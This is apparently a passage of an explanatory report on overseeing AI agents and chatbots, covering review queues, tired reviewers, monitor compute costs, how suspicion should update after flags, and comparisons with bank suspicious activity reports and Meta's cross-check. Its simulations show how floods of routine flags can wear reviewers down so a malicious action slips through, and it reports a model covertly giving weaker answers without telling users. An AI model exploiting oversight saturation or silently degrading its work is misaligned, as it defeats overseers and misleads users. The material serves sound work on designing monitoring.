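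When flags arrive as fast as the team can review them, or faster, the wait never levels off. The strict cut-off in the opening example raises about 60 more flags a day than the team can review. If the team took them in order, it would be a day behind after about a month and 11 days behind after a year. The team should either tighten the cut-off slightly or let the lowest-ranked flags expire and count them as unreviewed.

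Reviewing urgent flags first speeds them up a great deal and slows the rest modestly. Suppose a team can review 100 flags a day, 99 arrive, and the 20 most urgent go to the front of the queue. Those 20 clear in about half an hour on average instead of a day, while the other 79 take 30 hours. Sharing one queue also helps. Twenty such teams working separately, without priorities, would average 24 hours per flag. The same formula gives 1.2 hours for one team with 20 times the capacity and arrivals, though it ignores the minimum time a person needs for each review. Lykouris and Weng similarly recommend grouping cases that take a similar time to review, instead of keeping a queue for every type.

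Real platforms work with far larger numbers. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's researchers have used queueing theory and simulation to plan this work.

The number of incoming cases and the number of reviewers change from hour to hour, so a fixed cut-off can leave reviewers idle one day and overwhelmed the next. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to reviewers only if reviewing it would prevent more harm than it causes by making other posts wait longer. They estimate the harm from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so the cut-off rises as the queue grows. They prove the method is close to the best possible within their model, and in simulations it beat rules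 that ignored the queue.

When the review queue is full, holding doubtful actions for the same reviewers doesn't shorten it, because held actions need review too. The overseer can then only allow each action, block it or have an automated system check it.

### Tired reviewers

So far a reviewer's hundredth case has been as good as the first. Turan instead assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of recognising a dangerous action is

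r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C at 25, the chance is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then simulated a monitor that sent varying shares of the 125 test actions to this reviewer. Dangerous actions could get through if the monitor allowed them or the tired reviewer approved them. The table shows the escalation rate that let the fewest through.

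| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than the best rate in all three cases. The exact percentages don't apply to ordinary work, since about two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous. The order in which the reviewer sees the actions also matters. By the same formula, if everything were escalated but a reviewer with a C of 25 saw all 83 dangerous actions first, the reviewer would let through about 37% of them, fewer than at the safest rate in the table. No real monitor ranks actions that well, but ranking them somewhat better would also help.

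The formula also shows that a team's capacity depends on how its 2,000 daily reviews are divided among reviewers. If 40 people each do 50 reviews and C is 25, they recognise 87% of the harmful actions they see, or about 50 of the 58 in the opening example. If 20 people each do 100, they recognise 56%, or about 32.

Many harmless requests can wear a reviewer down in the same way. Turan simulated a malicious action arriving after a run of routine ones, with C again at 25. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 routine actions. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed reliable for about 100 routine actions. But the less sensitive monitor also allows more actions without any review.

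Floods of flags can also happen by accident. Kisielewicz and colleagues collected legitimate web requests that resembled attacks. Models set to escalate 5% of harmless traffic escalated between 8.2% and 33.5% of these requests. A sensible precaution is to limit the share of the review budget that one user, agent or service can use, and to investigate a sudden surge from one source as a single case.

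### Evidence on fatigue

Turan's result comes from a simulation, and the safest rate falls below 100% largely because the formula makes reviewers worse as they handle more cases. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an expert who improves during a short warm-up, peaks and then declines. In one set of tests, the expert's accuracy started between 70% and 90%, peaked between 80% and 100%, and could fall as low as 40%. The paper's system uses the number of cases the expert has handled to decide whether to send the next one, while keeping the total within a set range. It was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy stays constant, whatever share of cases the expert handled. If real reviewers also need to warm up, a few easy cases should come before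 the most important flags.

Alves and colleagues, Turan's other main source, gave each reviewer a firm limit per batch of cases but assumed that reviewers' accuracy stays constant. Their system predicts which reviewer is likely to judge each case correctly, then finds the best assignment within these limits. With nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. Limits per batch are more realistic than a monthly total, because a reviewer's free time last week doesn't help with today's flags.

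Data from real people suggest that performance does change, though not always in the way Turan assumed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. The radiologists raised false alarms more often later in the morning, whereas Turan's tired reviewer approves too much. Reviewers of flags who reacted like the radiologists would reverse more harmless actions.

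Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the project's attention checks. The researchers selected these nine because their accuracy had fallen, so their results don't show how common such large declines are. Fatigue may not have caused the decline in Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

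To test Turan's model properly, researchers would randomly assign reviewers to, say, 25, 50, 100 or 200 cases a day and plant harmful actions at random points in their queues. Harmful actions would need to be rare, as they are in practice, because reviewers who expect to find something may stay more alert. The researchers should also vary the length of breaks, and count both the harmful actions reviewers missed and the harmless ones they reversed. They could then fit r(ℓ) to the results and check whether a lower escalation rate does prevent more harm.

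In the meantime, a team could monitor its own reviewers by rechecking some of their decisions. Mou and colleagues' system similarly uses an expert's recent accuracy to decide whether to send them the next case. They tested it only on simulated experts, and it depends on learning fairly soon whether earlier decisions were right. Without such checks, a team may not notice the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before a particular failure gets through.

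### The compute budget

Automated reviewers don't tire, and a company can use them to get more from its budget for human review. Suppose a capable model investigates all 10,080 flags from the loose cut-off in the opening example, dismisses 95% of the false alarms and passes 90% of the harmful actions on to people. The team then receives about 570 flags, of which 72 are harmful. It sees 14 more harmful actions than with the strict cut-off and does about 1,430 fewer reviews. At $20 per human review, the savings would cover automated investigations costing up to about $2.80 each, before counting the extra harm found.

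A language model's check can cost far less than that. *StepShield* (2026) describes a monitor for agents in which written rules that cost nothing to run settle 74.2% of steps and a model judges the other 25.8%, at $0.0003 each. For a million actions, that comes to about $77, compared with $300 if the model judged everything. This saves about 74%, but the money saved would pay for only 11 human reviews at $20 each. If judging every action improved the ranking enough to avoid a dozen of those reviews, it would be cheaper.

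Companies whose monitors need more compute have to decide which cases to run them on. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a compute budget in which passing k% of cases from a lightweight probe to a larger model takes k% of the compute needed to run the larger model on every case. The paper compares sending the highest-scoring cases, the lowest-scoring ones and those around the median, where the probe might be least certain. It advises against the median method in deployment. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the median may fall near the boundary between them, but in traffic where one action in 10,000 is harmful, the median action is almost certainly harmless.

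The total compute used for monitoring can still be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model) being monitored, though the figure varies considerably across types of training and evaluation. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity check every token, then pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. This work helps explain why the overhead is close to the 23.7% of Anthropic's first classifiers and far above that of a probe alone.

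OpenAI hasn't published how much compute each stage uses. If, for example, the first stage used almost no compute and each investigation used twice as much as the activity it examined, investigating 10% of activity would add about 20% to the compute used by the activity itself. Halving the share investigated would reduce that overhead to about 10%, or let each investigation use twice as much compute for the same total. The first cut-off therefore affects how much compute is needed as well as how much of reviewers' time.

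According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't said what share of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be 10% of the total. The 20% doesn't include the time people spend responding to alerts.

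## What a flag should change afterwards

A flagged action has already run, so a flag is useful mainly for what it changes next. Reviewers may read only some flags, but software can respond to all of them, for example by checking the rest of a session more closely. The response should depend on how much suspicion the flag justifies, which for a single flag is often less than people expect.

### Updating suspicion

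Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its simplest form,

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a harmful action than a harmless one. It equals the monitor's recall divided by its false positive rate. The strict cut-off in the example of a company's agents had a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, so its ratio is 300. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 9,999 before a flag and 300 to 9,999 after it, which is about a 3% chance.

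Suppose a second monitor is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If it flags the same action, the odds of harm rise by another factor of 300, which takes the chance of harm from 3% to 90%. A repeat flag from the original monitor is much weaker evidence, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time will probably cause one again. If that monitor rereads the actions it has flagged, and flags 90% of the harmful ones again but also 30% of the harmless ones, a harmful action is only three times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged again. The repeat flag then raises the chance of harm from 3% to about 8%.

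A team can measure this ratio by labelling a sample of flagged cases and counting how often the harmful ones and the harmless ones get another flag. Until then, it is safer to treat several flags from one monitor as a single flag.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Some repeat flags add no information. Claude Fable 5's classifiers read the whole conversation, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a user who returns to Fable 5 after a switch to an Opus model may trigger them again if the original request is still there. One sentence could therefore cause three flags. An overseer who treated those flags as independent would put the chance of harm at 99.96%, when it is still the 3% it was after the first flag.

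The classifiers also check files, web search results and the model's stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. A flag triggered by a web page is poor evidence about the user whose search returned it, though it may be good evidence that the page is hostile.

Changing the cut-off creates a subtler form of double counting. In the company example, an action that scored between the loose and strict cut-offs was only 25 times more likely to be harmful, versus 300 times for one above the strict cut-off. If an overseer lowers the cut-off after a flag but gives every new flag the weight of one above the strict cut-off, a single false alarm can lead to a series of others.

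### How long suspicion should last

Ordinary behaviour after a flag is evidence too. Suppose a monitor flags 6% of sessions by users who mean harm and 0.02% of everyone else's, again a ratio of 300. Each session without a flag then lowers the odds that the user means harm by about 6%. If the chance of harmful intent starts at 3%, 39 such sessions would bring it below 0.28%, the point at which a review in the customer records example is no longer worthwhile.

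Circumstances also change. Projects end, companies update their agents, and people who were angry in March may have calmed down by June. If this happens at a steady rate, the suspicion left after t days is

p(t) = b + (p₀ − b) × 2^(−t/h),

where b is the base rate, p₀ the suspicion just after the flag, and h the half-life in days. With a half-life of 30 days, suspicion of 3% falls below 0.28% after about three and a half months. Suspicion of 90% takes a little over eight months. The half-life here is invented, but a company could estimate its own from how often flagged users do harm one, two or six months later.

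### Responses from mild to severe

The table lists seven responses to a flag, roughly in order of severity.

| Response | Reasonable trigger | Cost to a harmless user | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fuller records | Any flag | Less privacy | When a reviewer clears the flag, or on a fixed date |
| Run a costlier check | Any flag | A short wait, or none | When the check gives a verdict |
| Lower the cut-offs | A flag that the costlier check upholds | More refusals and interruptions | With the session, or as suspicion fades |
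| Hold the next irreversible step | Any remaining suspicion, if the step could do serious harm | A delay | When a reviewer answers |
| Narrow permissions | A flag on one type of action | Some work becomes impossible | When a reviewer restores them, or with the task |
| Pass the work to a weaker model | A request that is dangerous only with a stronger model's help | Worse answers | With the request or the conversation |
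| Undo the action | A reviewer's finding, or very strong evidence | Lost work | When someone restores the work |

A flag should first preserve the records, because they may otherwise be deleted before anyone reviews them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when users of its consumer products delete a conversation, the company removes it from its systems within 30 days. If an automated system has flagged the conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Once the text is gone, a mistaken score is hard to correct because nobody can reread the conversation. If a score's value as evidence about the user halved roughly every 30 days, almost none of it would remain after two years.

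A flag should usually get a more thorough check before it leads to anything the user would notice. In the last section's example, a capable model upheld the flag on 90% of harmful actions and 5% of false alarms. The chance that a flagged action is harmful rises from 3% to 35% if that model upholds the flag, and falls to 0.3% if it dismisses it. The check therefore spares most users whose harmless actions were flagged any further consequences.

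Lower cut-offs make sense when one harmful action suggests that more will follow. Suppose that when a flag is correct, one in ten of the agent's later actions in the session is also harmful. Each action after an unchecked flag then has about a 0.3% chance of being harmful, instead of 0.01%. Suppose also that one of these actions gets a middling score, which makes it 25 times more likely to be harmful. In an ordinary session its risk would be 0.25%, and at the costs in the customer records example the overseer should allow it without a flag. In the flagged session its risk is 6.8%, and the overseer should hold it.

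### How ChatGPT carries suspicion forward

OpenAI applies the same idea to people who may be in danger or dangerous to others. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or violence. A question that seems ordinary by itself may then get a more careful answer, such as one that leaves out dangerous details or suggests a safer alternative.

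OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk cases in which the danger became clear only over time. When the signs were spread across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, the gains were 16% and 50%, respectively. These gains presumably came more from the training that accompanied the summaries, since ChatGPT could already see the earlier messages. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

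In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention because a mistake in a summary can affect a harmless user's later conversations. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without summaries, which is reassuring about ordinary chats. The harder case is a harmless person with a summary who asks a borderline question, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, and OpenAI hasn't published how often such people get a worse answer.

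The summaries expire after a limited time, and psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on how long earlier context should count. The company hasn't said how long that is.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes further responses to signs of violence that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. It will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence. If it ends several, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. OpenAI also bans some accounts and refers some cases to the police.

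It makes sense to start with cautious answers and pause accounts only later, but a count of ended chats can include the same evidence several times. A crime novelist who keeps returning to one plot might have several chats ended because of one misunderstanding. OpenAI should count those chats as one warning sign unless the later ones contain something new. OpenAI also hasn't defined "warning sign" or said which chats are recent, so users can't tell when the extra caution ends.

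### Holding, narrowing, handing over and undoing

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) includes checkpoints where an agent pauses for a person's permission, clarification or other input. A flag can determine when such a checkpoint applies. Suppose an agent's next step is irreversible and could do $100,000 of harm. At the review costs and accuracy assumed for customer records, holding the step is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.0875%. The agent should therefore go ahead in an ordinary session, where the risk is 0.01%, but wait after a flag has raised the risk to 0.3%.

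Narrowing an agent's permissions restricts it for longer, so the restriction should cover only the kind of action that went wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving agents more authority over one class of action at a time, without treating good results in one class as evidence about another. Authority can also be removed one class at a time. An agent that deleted the wrong database records could lose the power to delete but still read files and run tests. It should regain that power after it has shown that it can delete records safely, which a run of successful tests wouldn't show.

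Passing work to a weaker model helps only if the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. For this reason, Anthropic has an Opus model answer some of the biology and cybersecurity requests sent to Fable 5. If an agent has misunderstood its task, a weaker model will probably make more mistakes.

After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus unless the user changes it back, which they can do at any time. Letting users switch back adds little risk because the classifiers still check every new request. ChatGPT has used a shorter switch for sensitive and emotional topics. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the system chose a model separately for each message and moved away from the default only temporarily. Switching for one message is enough when the risk lies in a particular request, but a longer switch is easier to justify when the whole project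 is risky.

A mistaken switch can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stop before any answer appears, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. (Distillation means using one model's answers to train another.) It says these classifiers have its lowest false positive rates. It doesn't charge for requests that its other classifiers stop at that point. Anthropic bills the Opus answer separately, at Opus rates.

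Undoing an action is the most drastic response because it can destroy good work, and colleagues may already have built on the result. If reversing a good edit costs $1,000, and reversing a bad one recovers 90% of $10,000, automatic reversal is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 10%. One flag puts that chance at 3%, and a second flag from the same monitor raises it only to 8%, but flags from two independent monitors raise it above 10%. The system should keep a copy of anything it reverses.

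### What happens if nobody looks in time

Some reviews come too late to help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it had to read.

A deadline can prevent a flag from waiting indefinitely. The action runs at once, but if nobody has reviewed it by a set time, the agent pauses before its next irreversible step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent remains free to proceed, from a gate, where the decision controls what the agent can do next. A deadline adds a gate to an advisory review, but only for flags that nobody reviews in time. The main advantage is that these flags then stop work, so people notice them as they would an unanswered approval request.

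The review deadline should depend on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. Suppose a flagged edit has a 3% chance of being bad, and the share of the harm that can be undone starts at 90% and halves every 12 hours. At the costs in the customer records example, a $20 review is worth doing up to about 41 hours after the edit. A 41-hour deadline would still be too long, because only 45% of the harm can be undone after 12 hours.

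Short deadlines require spare reviewing time. In the simple queueing model from the last section, the share of flags that miss a deadline is

e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × deadline),

with the deadline in days. The table gives the results for a team that can review 100 flags a day.

| Flags arriving per day | Miss a 4-hour deadline | Miss a 12-hour deadline | Miss a 24-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
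| 80 | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 90 | 19% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 95 | 43% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 99 | 85% | 61% | 37% |

With a 12-hour deadline, fewer than one flag a day would expire and pause an agent if there were 90 flags a day, but about 60 would if there were 99. A company short of reviewers would turn most of its flags into delayed holds, and its staff might start clearing flags without reading them to keep the agents running. Managers can check for this by planting known harmful cases among the flags. They can also limit the pause to steps that can't be reversed, so that an agent waiting for a review can still do other work.

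Stopping isn't always safe, either. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, so it should stop at a point where the system still works. If a flagged user is in distress, ending the conversation could leave them alone when they need help. In that case, after a missed deadline, the AI should by default keep answering, but more carefully, and suggest that the person contact someone.

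### Whether to tell the flagged party

At its release, Fable 5 had hidden limits as well as visible ones. When a classifier detected a request about developing advanced AI models, the model still answered, but less effectively and without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic defended the hidden limits as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

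Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling". But *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose the limits it told users about, even if they were frustrating. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the hidden limits visible. Requests in this category now get the same notice and switch of model as requests in the others.

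Secrecy is reasonable in some ways, because a notice confirms to an attacker that a request was detected and can warn a suspect before investigators have enough evidence. But hidden limits also harm honest users, who may rely on a poor answer without knowing that a better model or another source could help. They can also undermine research. One developer, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, pointed out that test results couldn't be compared while nobody knew which answers the system had weakened.

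Much of this dispute is resolved if an overseer treats watching a user separately from giving them worse service. Sending a conversation to a reviewer without telling the user does little immediate damage if they are harmless, and there may be good reasons to delay telling them. Once the flag changes what the user receives, they should know, though the notice needn't reveal which words triggered the flag. Fable 5, for instance, displays a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model answered. ChatGPT's 2025 system named the active model only if the user asked.

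Some responses to a flag work only if people see them. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. Vanderbilt's warnings about patient records also had to be seen to work, although they put off some honest staff.

Sometimes the company also tells a third party. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. OpenAI is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. Alerting a parent calls for stronger evidence than giving a more cautious answer does, because restoring the account won't make the parent forget the accusation.

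### Objections from privacy

Fuller records and safety summaries preserve some of the most sensitive things people write. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* points out that child safety has been used before to weaken privacy protections. A note that someone once seemed suicidal could harm that person if it leaked, even if it was accurate and OpenAI wrote it to protect them.

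Companies answer this objection by restricting what they keep, how long they keep it and who can read it. OpenAI's summaries are narrow and temporary, and it doesn't use them to personalise ordinary chats. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic to its most capable models, including from business customers. It says it logs every time a person opens the data, doesn't train new models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

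Anthropic's rule applies whether or not a conversation has been flagged. Keeping only flagged conversations would expose far fewer people, but it could miss an attack spread over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic also uses the data to find and reduce false positives, so some of the benefit goes to people it flagged by mistake.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also suggests that governments could see data kept for safety. Its evidence is thin. Forrester observes that the 30 days match a White House executive order, but that order is about companies sharing new models with the government before release, not customers' conversations. The general worry is still sound, because a court can demand any record that exists. Access logs can't prevent that, so the best protection is to delete the data on time.

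### Objections from lasting suspicion

When a flag means a 3% chance of harm, 97 of every 100 flagged cases are harmless. Some users are also flagged more often than others, since a virologist or a security tester may trigger flags every working day. If each flag makes the next one more likely, these people could get permanently worse service because of their work.

Broad flags should carry very little weight afterwards. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. At a rate of 5%, even a classifier that caught every harmful session would be only 20 times more likely to trigger on one than on the average session. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a switch would raise the chance that a given session was harmful from 0.01% to at most 0.2%. That may justify having Opus answer a dangerous question, but it is a poor reason to distrust the account a week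 later.

Strictly applied, Bayes' rule would keep some suspicion on a person even after a reviewer clears them. Suppose a reviewer recognises four in five harmful cases and never accuses anyone wrongly. If they clear a case with a 3% chance of harm, the chance falls to 0.6%, which is still 60 times the base rate. A company could reasonably drop the remaining suspicion anyway. The loss in safety is small, since more than 99% of the people it cleared would be harmless, and users have little reason to appeal against a flag if winning changes nothing.

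People can also supply evidence in their own favour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programmes that can give fewer restrictions to people doing legitimate security work and to life sciences organisations. Verification lowers the starting odds of misuse, so the same flag leads to less suspicion. Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" to refine the safeguards on its Opus models, but it doesn't say what they are, so users can't tell whether an old false alarm still counts against them. An independent biologist can't join the life sciences programme, which is for organisations, but can report the mistake, reword the request or accept the weaker model's answer.

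## What happens in review queues outside AI

Banks, social media companies, security teams and hospitals began handling flagged cases long before AI companies did. Some let a flagged payment or post go ahead while it waits for review, and auditors have looked into how often anyone reviews it and how long that takes.

### The life of a flagged case

A case enters the queue when software or a person flags something. Software or staff then group flags about the same event or person so that one reviewer can judge them together. This saves time, but it makes the review rate ambiguous. Suppose 1,000 flags form 200 cases, of which 20 contain 41 flags each and 180 contain one each. Reviewers who open the 20 large cases and 80 of the small ones have reviewed 50% of the cases but 90% of the flags. A new flag can go unread if it is added to a closed case, so new evidence should reopen the case.

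The next step is to decide which items in the queue to review first. *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* lists what Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, considers when it ranks posts for a second review: how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the first decision is to be wrong, how many people will probably see the post, and who posted it.

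What the reviewer sees can matter as much as the order. One of Meta's senior review teams had no expertise in the languages or regions it judged, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. It relied on translations and background from a regional team, so a mistake in a translation could decide the case. (Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post.)

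After the decision, whoever maintains the monitor should learn whether the flag was right. An expiry rule should cover cases that nobody decides in time. It can leave the action in place, reverse it or keep the case open indefinitely.

A review can fail to prevent harm in three ways, one for each term that determines a flag's value in the cost model.

| Failure | Term | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
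| Nobody opens the case | q, the review rate | Share of flags that expire or close unread |
| Someone opens it too late | s, the recoverable share | Share of the harm that a reviewer can still prevent |
| Someone opens it and misjudges it | d, the chance of recognising harm | Share of known harmful cases, planted in the queue, that reviewers recognise |

Because the terms multiply, it is useful to find out which one is lowest. If a team opens half of its flags, recognises 80% of the harm it sees and can still prevent half of that harm, it prevents 20% of the total. Recognising all the harm it sees would raise this to 25%, reviewing soon enough to prevent 90% of the harm it recognises would raise it to 36%, and opening every flag would raise it to 40%.

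### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on transactions they suspect involve crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and law enforcement agencies can search them. A bank that reports a payment can still process it and profit from it, according to a BuzzFeed News investigation that drew on a large collection of SARs.

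Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total averages about 13,000 a day.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of the institute's members about their alerts and reports in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept such records, the median bank received follow-up inquiries from law enforcement on 4% of its SARs. If that rate applied to all 19, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

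The 4% counts only SARs that led investigators to contact the bank, and investigators can read and use a report without contacting it. The figure also comes from banks that want lighter reporting duties. BuzzFeed News' sources said most SARs are never read, but FinCEN's annual review doesn't give the share that anyone opened.

FinCEN instead publishes the share of investigations that involve reports. In the 2025 fiscal year, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report. These reports include SARs and reports of large cash transactions. Only about one investigation in ten began with a SAR. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to either kind of report ranged from 15.1% for international terrorism to 47.6% for a programme on organised crime and drugs.

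These figures show that the reports can be useful, but not that agencies use most of them. FinCEN counted about 20,000 SARs that mentioned subjects in five FBI programmes, equal to 0.4% of a year's filings. The total share must be higher because other agencies use SARs too. Still, reports could help with nearly half of a programme's investigations even if nobody opened the vast majority of them.

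FinCEN also says that about 90% of the users it surveyed find the data valuable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that people who receive free information usually say they value it, so the survey doesn't measure whether the system works. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

The evidence is better on how often agencies open the cash reports, which banks must file whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main search system to open about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. During 2023, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the decade's reports, counting both that system and the copies some agencies keep in their own systems.

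These percentages shouldn't be applied to SARs, because large cash payments are reported whether or not they look suspicious. But the cash reports show how a cut-off can become outdated if nobody revisits it. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

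### Why banks report so much

A bank's internal alert is a flag, but the suspicious activity report (SAR) the bank sends to the government is more like a log entry, which an investigator may find years later by searching for a name. The SAR does little to stop the payment that prompted it, but it can still be worthwhile, since a report that seems unimportant alone may connect two suspects.

The people who write SARs also rarely learn whether their reports helped. The GAO found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell banks. The GAO had noted in an earlier report, also titled *Bank Secrecy Act*, that banking representatives wanted more of this feedback. Without it, a bank can count its SARs but can't tell whether it is filing the right ones.

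The people who decide whether to file a SAR don't have to make time to read it. The Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a 2024 Bank Policy Institute survey that found each SAR takes an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. But not filing can cost a bank more. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties for breaches of the law that requires these reports and imposes other duties. A bank that is unsure therefore has good reason to file, even if it doubts that anyone will read the report.

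FinCEN also runs a much smaller and faster service for victims of online fraud. Its Rapid Response Program took 392 referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, covering $362.6 million in stolen money. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million, about 26%, to victims within the year. The program probably receives cases that victims noticed early, so it wouldn't do as well with an average SAR. Still, it shows that a completed payment can be partly recovered if someone is ready to act on the report.

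### Asking for consent in Britain

Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can hold it, report it to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent to go ahead. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank can proceed as if it had consent. A refusal normally stops the payment for up to 31 more days to give investigators time to seek an order over the money. A court can extend this period.

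The hold gives investigators a chance to act while the money is still in the account. It also delays honest customers, who may need the money for wages or a house purchase, and the bank may be unable to tell them why. The expiry rule limits that delay, but it also means that a request counts as approved if nobody reads it in time. If the agency fell far enough behind, the British system would work like the American one with a week's delay added.

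### Meta's cross-check programme

In 2013, Meta began a programme, now known as cross-check, to avoid wrongly removing posts by prominent users. When software or a reviewer decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it. A post by a user on a cross-check list stayed up, fully visible, until further reviewers confirmed the decision. About 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were on the lists in October 2021.

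The Wall Street Journal revealed many details of Meta's cross-check program in September 2021. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, and the Board published its opinion in December 2022. When Meta briefed the Board, it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. Cross-check sent about 0.01% of the content, or roughly 10,000 items a day, to reviewers who could consider context and make exceptions.

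Final decisions on posts from listed users took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta's target for the first of the extra reviews was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation.

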